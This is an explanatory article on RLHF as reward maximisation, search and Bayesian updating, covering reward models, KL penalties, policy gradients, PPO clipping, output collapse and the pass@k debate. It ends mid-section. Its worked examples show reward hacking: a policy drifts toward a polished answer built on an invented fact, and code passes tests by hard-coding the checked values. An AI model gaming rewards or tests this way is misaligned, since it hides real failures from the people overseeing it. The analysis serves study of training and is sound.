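# Reinforcement learning from human feedback described as optimisation and search

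## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system towards behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. People compare examples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce what that model predicts people would prefer. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human choices between stretches of play to train agents in Atari games, and by 2019 researchers had applied the idea to language models (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, and OpenAI said it used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year. RLHF is now one of several stages that follow pretraining, the first phase, in which a network learns to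 predict the next piece of text from the web.

Researchers variously describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as maximising a reward, Bayesian updating, picking the best of many samples, or searching through possible texts. All of these descriptions include a model that produces outputs, a score for each output, and usually a penalty for moving too far from the starting point.

### A language model as a distribution

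A language model takes a prompt x and produces a complete response, the output y, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole output, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. For example, an output of two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 has probability 0.3.

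For a given prompt, the model is a probability distribution over every output it could give. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. The network's weights determine the probabilities, so training a policy means moving probability from some outputs to others.

Lambert's book gives an example of the result. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after pretraining alone, produced the right name and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the Llama model with RLHF and other later training, named George W. Bush, added his dates in office and stopped. Both models had the fact, but the later training had changed the probability of the text around it.

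### From comparisons to a reward model

The InstructGPT pipeline has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers (about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, mostly written by people). This produces the reference model π0, from which later training starts. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them (33,000 prompts). Finally, they train the policy against the reward model (31,000 prompts).

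RLHF uses comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The training record contains only the prompt, the two outputs and the user's choice.

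Anthropic's early interface had raters show how strongly they preferred one output over another on an eight-point scale, but the reward model's training data recorded only which output they preferred. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The preferred output in a pair may still be wrong, because raters only have to judge it better than the other.

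To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength and that the chance of winning a comparison is that output's share of the two strengths combined. If strength is the exponential of a score r, the chance depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

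Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The model also wrongly assumes that all raters judge by the same hidden scores, when real raters often disagree.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by a small one that gives a single number. For each pair in which a rater preferred y1, the loss is

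−log σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)).

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred output 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the preferred output scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. Pairs in the wrong order have the most influence, because the slope of the loss is 0.73 when the preferred output trails by 1 and only 0.27 when it leads by 1. Liu and colleagues point out that if training adjusts only the last layer, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. Developers commonly make a single pass through the comparisons, because further passes tend to fit the quirks of the particular pairs.

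### The training loop and its penalty

Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a person to judge each output. They draw a prompt, generate one or more outputs from the policy, and score them with the reward model. A policy-gradient algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs with better-than-expected scores more probable and the others less probable. Developers repeat this cycle many times, each time using new outputs from the updated policy.

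This is a simpler problem than most of reinforcement learning. A program learning to balance a pole on a moving cart makes many small decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. In standard RLHF the prompts come from a fixed collection, the whole output counts as one action, and one score arrives at the end. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandit: pull a lever, see the payout, start again. (Long conversations and software agents need the fuller version.)

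Left to itself, the loop would follow the reward model wherever its scores led. That is risky because the comparisons cover only some kinds of text, and a policy under training can drift towards outputs that were rare or absent among them. Good predictions on the original pairs do not guarantee good scores there. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

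The average runs over prompts and over the policy's own outputs, and the number β sets how much the penalty counts. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)), summed over all outputs y.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training changes the policy's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The policy's divergence from the reference model is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. It would be zero if the policy had not changed. With a penalty weight of β, this change improves the training objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.368β, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to raise the score.

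KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a true distance, although engineers often call it "KL distance". Swapping the two distributions in the example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. The order used in the RLHF objective heavily penalises putting probability on outputs that the reference model almost never gives. If "no" had started at 0.01 and training had raised it to 0.5, the divergence would have been 1.61 nats, over four times as much for a slightly larger shift in probability.

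The sum over all outputs is too large to compute for a real model, so developers estimate it by sampling outputs from the current policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the policy and under a frozen copy of the reference model. The exact optimum of the penalised objective, however, has a simple formula, known as the tilted distribution. Each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

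### Four outputs and two kinds of reward

A small example makes the different descriptions of RLHF easier to compare. Suppose a prompt has exactly four possible outputs: A is useless, B is passable, C is good, and D is confident and polished but rests on an invented fact.

| Output | Starting probability | Reward-model score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
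| C | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | −1 |

The true reward measures how well an output does what the designers want. In practice they cannot observe it, so they estimate it with the reward model's score. In this example, the estimate is exactly right for A, B and C and badly wrong for D. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that a rater would choose D over C 73% of the time, whereas a rater who judged by the true rewards would choose C 95% of the time.

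The average score at the start is 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75, and the average true reward is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.55. The whole gap of 0.20 comes from D, which the reward model overrates by 4 points but which appears only 5% of the time. An error on an output does little harm while that output is rare. If training makes D common, the average score can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

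### Optimisation and search

Optimisation means adjusting quantities to raise or lower a number. In RLHF, the quantities are the policy's weights and the number is the average score minus the penalty. Search means going through candidates to find one that scores well or passes a test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens, so any practical search can examine only a tiny fraction of them and has to select which ones.

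The word "search" is ambiguous because the candidates can be outputs or policies. A search over outputs looks for a good response to one prompt without changing the weights. In the miniature case it ends with a letter, and the next prompt needs a new search. The simplest version is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score; Liu and colleagues call it "a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output". A search over policies looks for a better distribution over outputs. In the miniature case it ends with four new probabilities, and in a real model it ends with new weights that affect the response to every prompt. RLHF training is a search over policies, though it moves through the space of policies in small steps and never compares finished candidates.

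Training over policies still depends on which outputs the policy produces. In a batch of ten samples from the starting policy above, the chance that D never appears is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If D doesn't appear, the reward model never scores it, so the high score it would have received doesn't affect the update.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Search, Verify and Feedback*, put both kinds of search into one scheme. A system generates candidate outputs (search), applies one or more judges to them (verify), and uses the verdicts to improve what the model produces (feedback). The feedback may change the weights, or it may only change the response to the prompt at hand, so the scheme covers methods without any training as well. Their mapping of RLHF is short:

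| Stage | In RLHF | In reinforcement learning terms |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The policy writes a batch of outputs, one token after another | Choosing actions |
| Verify | The reward model scores them | The reward function |
| Feedback | Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, updates the weights | Improving the policy |

Guan and colleagues call the first step "linear search" because the model picks one token at a time and never goes back to try another branch. A reward model judges the samples because having humans judge every one would be too slow and expensive. This reward model is the verifier, and it is built before the loop begins by collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model to them.

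The mapping is accurate, but it uses "search" so broadly that drawing one ordinary output from a model counts, even without comparing candidates. The scheme's formal objective is the expected total reward, with no penalty for distance from the reference model. It is therefore an incomplete description of RLHF, because that penalty strongly affects the result of training.

### Learned and checkable rewards

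A verifier can also be an ordinary program. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a Python function to compute Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs the model's code and checks that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the loop is otherwise much the same. If a prompt instead asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics, no short program can test whether the explanation is clear and helpful, so the score has to come from a model of human preferences.

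A checkable reward is harder to exploit than a learned one, but it is still a stand-in for what the designers want. For example, if a function is tested only on 0, 1 and 10, it could pass by returning the right values for those inputs and nonsense for every other number.

With a learned reward, the hard part is estimating a score from noisy human choices, whereas Liu and colleagues note that with a checkable reward it is exploration, since correct outputs may be rare. If the model always or never solves a problem, its outputs all get the same reward, so the algorithm can't learn from comparing them. Many developers therefore keep only the training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

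In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) describe RLVR as the de facto method in mathematics and code, while reward models trained on preferences are used for open-ended requests. They also found that reasoning learned through RLVR on mathematics did not carry over well to open-ended requests. Open models trained this way did worse than standard instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a test built from real user queries. Their method had the model write out its reasoning before answering and scored the answer with a preference reward model. It beat matched RLHF runs without the reasoning by 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks.

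The two kinds of reward do not divide neatly between mathematics and conversation. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that rule-based checkers often fail when the answer is a matrix or a long formula, which can be written correctly in many forms. They collected 168 cases in which a widely used checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed on whether an answer matched the reference, and had people decide which was right. The o3 model was right in 94% of them. This figure does not give the checker's overall error rate, because the sample contained only disagreements. Aggarwal and colleagues then used a language model that reasons before judging as the source of reward, both for mathematics and for tasks with no reference answer.

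Large training recipes combine RLHF and RLVR. DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that made RLVR famous, was trained at length on checkable problems, then finished with a stage that combined checkable rewards and preference reward models. Lambert reports that by 2026 several labs were training separate specialist models, with heavy use of reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one. The KL penalty remains the most common restraint in RLHF, but many teams training reasoning models have dropped it because their rewards are harder to exploit and they want the policy to explore further from its starting point.

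## Raising expected reward by sampling and reweighting

The plainest description of RLHF is that training maximises the policy's average score. For a single prompt x, that average is

J = E[r(x, y)] = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y),

where E stands for the average over outputs drawn from the policy. Leaving out the KL penalty makes the problem simple enough to work through by hand, and the result still accounts for most of what happens in a single training step.

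### The policy gradient

To raise J, a developer needs its gradient, written ∇J: the list of slopes that gives how fast J changes with each of the network's weights. Three steps of algebra turn it into an average that developers can estimate by sampling. (The formulas omit the prompt.)

1. The scores don't depend on the policy's weights, so only the probabilities change: ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).
2. The slope of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives ∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).
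3. A sum weighted by π is an average over outputs drawn from π, so ∇J = E[r ∇log π].

The last line describes a procedure that draws some outputs, scores them, finds the change in the weights that would make each output more likely, multiplies that change by the output's score, and averages the results. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

In practice developers subtract a baseline b from every score. This doesn't change the average, because probabilities always sum to one: if some go up, others must come down by the same total, so Σ ∇π = 0 and therefore E[∇log π] = 0. The policy gradient becomes

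∇J = E[(r − b) ∇log π].

The difference r − b is called the advantage. When b is near the average score, training makes better-than-average outputs more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. PPO usually trains a second network to predict b. GRPO, a variant common in reasoning training that uses less compute, samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their mean score as b.

### The pushes in the four-output example

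A network outputs numbers called logits, which are turned into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Suppose each of the four outputs in the earlier example has its own logit. This is a simplification, because a real language model has logits for tokens, which share weights. The policy gradient with respect to an output's logit is then π(y) · (r(y) − J), the output's probability times the difference between its score and the average score J. At the start, J is 0.75.

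| Output | Probability | Score minus average | Push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0.05 | 2.25 | 0.1125 |

D has the highest score but gets a smaller push than C, because the policy produces it only a third as often. Adding these pushes to the logits, recomputing them and repeating gives the following path:

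| Updates | A | B | C | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 1.99 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 2.40 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 2.83 |

For the first ten updates, the policy mostly moves towards C, the output the designers want. Once the average score passes 2, C scores below average, so further updates make C less likely and the policy shifts towards D. Stopping at update 8 would give a developer a much better model than stopping at update 20, even though the average score rises throughout.

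The table uses exact pushes, but real training estimates them from samples, and the baseline greatly affects the precision of those estimates. An estimate of A's push from one sampled output is right on average, but its standard deviation is 0.44 with no baseline and 0.24 with b = 0.75. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the Bradley-Terry predictions the same but raises the standard deviation without a baseline to 5.4. The developer would then need about 500 times as many samples to match the precision of using a baseline at the new average.

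### What clipping changes

Generating outputs is slow, so developers prefer to take several gradient steps on each batch. But the policy gradient formula is valid only for samples from the current policy, and after the first step the batch comes from a slightly older one. If the steps continue, a few samples can change the policy by a large amount.

PPO limits this. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that produced the batch. In a language model the action is usually a single token. With advantage A, PPO maximises the average of

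min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip holds ρ within the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote the batch. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability beyond 0.12 earns nothing more, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, the same happens below 0.08. The "min" keeps the correction alive in the other direction: if updates to other tokens have dragged a good token down to 0.05, the gradient still pushes it back up.

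Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same algorithm with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task. A penalty on KL divergence from the previous policy averaged 0.74 at its best setting. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the scores don't carry over to language models, though the same clipped objective is used to train them. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this objective as a low-compute approximation to a trust region, which is a limit on how far one update can move the policy.

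Clipping changes how the policy moves towards the optimum, but not the optimum itself. On the first step of each batch, every ratio is 1, so the update is the ordinary policy gradient. PPO then measures the next batch's ratios from the updated policy, so a token's probability could rise by 20% per batch, from 0.10 to 0.12 after one batch and to 0.62 after ten. The clip doesn't use the reference model, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can drift from that model over many batches.

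### Collapse onto one output

J is a weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the highest score, which is D's 3. Moving 0.01 of probability from C to D raises J by 0.01 × (3 − 2), and moving probability to D from any other output also raises J. J therefore reaches its maximum of 3 when D has probability 1, and the average true reward is then −1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this problem is separate from any fault in the reward model, even though D is a bad output. Even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, the best policy under J gives the top-scoring output every time. If several outputs tie for the top score, J is the same however the policy divides its probability among them, so the objective does nothing to preserve variety.

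The best-known demonstration is in Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman's *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward of 1 for any text containing a chosen word and 0 otherwise. One of the words was "Paris", which GPT-2 uses in about one text in 2,000. An ordinary sentence mentioning Paris would have earned the full reward, and repeating the word earned nothing extra. The model trained with REINFORCE still ended up producing a narrow set of texts that repeated "Paris" over and over, because a model that is likely to produce the word at every opportunity is very unlikely to leave it out of a text entirely.

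Another of their experiments is more telling because the collapsed text was fluent. They multiplied the reward by the text's original probability under GPT-2, so gibberish received almost no reward. When the target was the word "Vampire", the trained model produced the same line from a trading card game in all 10,000 samples. When the target was text that a classifier rated very positive, all 10,000 were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. Korbak and colleagues cite milder forms of this degeneration in translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation.

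Collapse is not clearly bad in every case. If a prompt has one right answer, designers want a policy that always gives it. Korbak and colleagues concede that this argument has some force for tasks such as translation, but note that a spread of outputs gives information about the model's uncertainty, and that some methods get better answers by sampling many times and taking the most common result. Designers who want variety could also reward it directly, for instance by scoring ten outputs as a set. Training could then still be described as reward maximisation, but the reward would be harder to specify. Most RLHF developers instead use the KL penalty, which makes a spread of outputs optimal.

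Practical runs also stop well before the optimum, often after a few passes through the prompts. How quickly the policy improves therefore matters, and this depends on more than whether the reward model ranks outputs correctly.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Each push in the four-output example is proportional to the gap between an output's score and the average. If the outputs the policy usually produces all have nearly the same score, every push is tiny. Reward variance measures how much the scores vary. It is the average squared gap between the score and its mean over the policy's own samples, and it is 0.79 for the starting policy in the example.

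Suppose a fifth output, E, is excellent but has a starting probability of one in a billion. A new reward model scores D at 0, A at 0.01, B at 0.02, C at 0.03 and E at 3. It ranks every pair correctly, whereas the original model puts D above A, B and C. But with the new model, C's first push falls from 0.1875 to 0.0022, and one update raises the average true reward by 0.0015 instead of 0.15. Early in training, the true reward therefore rises a hundred times faster with the original model, despite its serious error. Multiplying all the new scores by 100 would restore the pushes, but E would then score 300, and a single sample of it would outweigh everything else in its batch.

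Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. The time training needs to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the score. They also proved, for policies with a separate logit for each output, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. Since variance depends on what the policy produces, the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another.

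They needed a measurable true reward for their experiments, so they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a stand-in, known as a gold reward model. They trained five reward models on preferences from ArmoRM, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own outputs. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. After putting all the reward models on a common scale, they used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model.

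The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The five learned models ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's output pairs correctly and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. Training on the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the learned models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned model could even raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

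These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be taken as typical. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With the learned models, the gold reward levelled off sooner, and in long runs it could fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most for every policy, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise to match. Reward variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, because picking the top output depends only on the order of the scores.

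With a checkable reward, if the model always or never solves a prompt, the reward's variance on that prompt is zero, and so is the gradient.

### The dispute over new solutions

A policy gradient learns from what the policy samples, but training can make outputs common even if the reference model would practically never produce them. GPT-2, for example, would practically never write a page consisting of the word "Vampire", yet training for that word got it to do so. This presumably happened in stages, with each increase in the word's use making texts with more mentions likely enough to sample. It is harder to tell whether training also finds *good* outputs that are this rare, such as solutions to problems that the reference model can't solve.

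The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k at large k gives a rough idea of which problems it can solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) compared models before and after training with checkable rewards on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. With one sample per problem (k = 1), the trained models were well ahead. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the reference models caught up and passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter reference model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On AIME24,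 a hard mathematics competition, the reference model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the reference model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. On AIME24, it had one for 5 out of 6, leaving aside an ambiguous case. The code results also suggest that the models' successes weren't luck, since guessing a program that passes every unit test is close to impossible.

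They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the reference model. Per token, the solutions were as probable as the reference model's own most typical outputs. This test covered only two problems, so it is weak support for the broad claim that all of the trained model's reasoning was already present in the reference model. The comparison with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, is more persuasive. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its reference model at every k, which shows that the measure can detect an expansion.

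The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained models with PPO, GRPO and four other algorithms, and measured how far each model's pass@1 fell short of the reference model's pass@256. On held-out problems of the kind used in training, the shortfall was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 by a lot, which is surprising if the penalty is meant to preserve variety.

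#### Replies from longer and more selective training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their findings. The best-known argument that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries comes from ProRL, a 2025 paper. But longer training on the same problems can have the opposite effect. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

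Their explanation starts with how training divides its updates among problems. A typical run samples eight outputs per problem. If just one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further updates on that problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but they keep concentrating probability on the solutions the policy already favours. By the end of the run, the model got seven or eight attempts right on 64% of the problems, up from 16% at the start.

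On this account, a model may have learned something new in training even if its average fell. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the reference model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. A larger number of other problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain. This is direct evidence against the strong reading of Yue and colleagues, though 256 failures don't prove that a problem was impossible. A model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

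They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no correct output to reinforce, these updates can only make the failed attempts less likely, which shifts probability to the model's other possible outputs. Pass@256 still rose above the reference model's on the harder benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a refined version of the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. AIME has 30 problems, so the gain is three more problems solved. On two larger benchmarks the method roughly matched the reference model at k = 256, and its pass@1 was lower than that of some standard methods.

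Other work from 2026 is similarly divided. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can expand reasoning capacity when the problems are suitably ordered. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes training's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training improved arithmetic by changing the distribution of outputs and left the model's internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

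The evidence suggests that, in ordinary runs on models of this size, most of the improvement comes from the model more reliably producing solutions it could already find. Some new solutions appear, but the standard recipe tends to lose more solutions than it gains because it keeps training on problems the model can already solve. How far this holds for much larger models and longer, more varied training is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues used one training set and 7-billion-parameter models, and the largest models Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters.

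Most of this evidence comes from checkable rewards, and it applies only loosely to RLHF. Pass@k needs a clear line between success and failure, which a request for advice or a poem doesn't have. A learned reward model also gives graded scores, so training rarely stalls for lack of a successful sample. But when a learned reward model gives a rare output an unusually high score, the score may be wrong, as with D. RLHF developers also usually keep a KL penalty, which the main experiments on both sides of the dispute left out.

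## Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

The KL penalty changes which policy is best. Leaving out the prompt again, the full RLHF objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

When RLHF penalises divergence from the reference model, the optimal policy gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce, not only the highest-scoring one. Korbak and colleagues read this optimum as the result of a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior (the starting beliefs) and the reward is the evidence used to revise it. They argue in their abstract that fine-tuning is best viewed as "approximating a pre-defined target distribution", and that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for it.

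### Deriving the target

The slope of J with respect to the probability of an output y is

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) − β.

If this were higher for one output than for another, moving a little probability to the output with the higher slope would raise J. At the optimum, then, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) has the same value for every output. Calling that value c and solving for π gives

π(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−c/β).

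The last factor doesn't depend on y, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. If Z is the sum of π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, the optimum is the tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that the optimum is unique because J is strictly concave.

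The formula also shows what J measures. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r in the objective makes the π0 terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy affects only the last term. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same thing as minimising the divergence from π*, and any policy falls short of the best possible J by exactly β times that divergence. (This is a different divergence from the one in the penalty, which runs to π0.)

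For the four-output example with β = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

| Output | Starting probability | exp(score) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 7.39 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 20.09 | 1.004 | 0.293 |

The products sum to Z = 3.43. The average score rises from 0.75 to 1.76 and the policy moves 0.53 nats from the reference model, so J is 1.23, which equals log Z. A policy that always gave D would score 3 but would be 3.00 nats from the reference model, so its J would be about 0.004. Total collapse is therefore worse under the penalised objective than no training, which gives a J of 0.75.

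D's probability has risen almost sixfold, while the average true reward has barely moved, from 0.55 to 0.59. With β = 2, the target would give D a probability of only 14%, and the average true reward would be 0.67. Lowering β to 0.5 would raise D's probability to 65% and reduce the average true reward to −0.05.

### In what sense the update is Bayesian

Bayes' theorem is easiest to see in odds. Before training, C is three times as likely as D. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores imply odds of 0.37 to 1 that a rater prefers C to D. Multiplying the two gives 1.10 to 1, which is the ratio of their probabilities after training, 0.323 and 0.293. At β = 1, the predicted preference odds therefore serve as the likelihood ratio in a Bayesian update.

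The analogy is weaker at other values of β, because a developer chooses how strong the evidence is, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating the data determine it. Setting β to 0.5 squares the preference odds, as if a second, independent rater had given the same verdict. Fan therefore calls the result a generalised Bayesian posterior and exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account so far offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

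Suppose a developer makes the tuned model the new reference model and trains again with the same reward model and the same β. The new target is proportional to π0 exp(2r/β), so two rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.5. A strict Bayesian would object that the developer has counted the same evidence twice. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) similarly proves that retraining a model on its own goal-directed outputs corresponds to folding the posterior into the reward and, in deterministic settings, to lowering the temperature, which plays the role of β here.

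### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues see the main practical benefit of the Bayesian view as splitting fine-tuning into two problems. The first is modelling, or deciding which distribution over outputs the designers want, and the second is inference, or finding a way to sample from something close to it.

Exponentiating the reward is one way to choose a target. If designers want a dialogue system that never curses but otherwise behaves as before, they can set the probability of every text with a curse word to zero and rescale the rest. In the four-output example, a fact-checker that ruled out D would leave A at 0.53, B at 0.32 and C at 0.16. The remaining outputs keep their relative frequencies, so this target doesn't favour repeating one stock sentence.

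Inference also has several forms. RLHF uses variational inference, which looks for the network weights whose distribution comes closest to the target. Other methods leave the weights alone and change how the model generates text. The simplest is rejection sampling, which produces the tilted distribution by filtering drafts. In the example, we can subtract 3 from every score, so that the highest is 0, and keep each draft with probability exp(score). Then 5% of A drafts survive, 14% of B drafts, 37% of C drafts and every D draft. The survivors follow the tilted distribution exactly, but only about one draft in six survives. With real models and small β, rejection sampling discards too many drafts to be practical, whereas training does its computation once, in advance.

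The split between modelling and inference separates two kinds of failure. If a policy matches the target perfectly and gives D 29% of the time, the inference has succeeded and the target is wrong, so a better optimiser would not help. If the policy no longer gives C at all, the target is fine and the approximation is bad. In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a collection of forum posts and replies, Korbak called modelling the more neglected problem because researchers seldom treat the target as something they can write down and analyse. Korbak expected inference to improve anyway, since statisticians work on it for many other purposes.

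### Two directions of divergence

Because KL divergence isn't symmetric, a policy can be close to the target in two senses. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), which penalises a policy for giving outputs that the target rarely gives. The forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), penalises it for failing to give outputs that the target does give.

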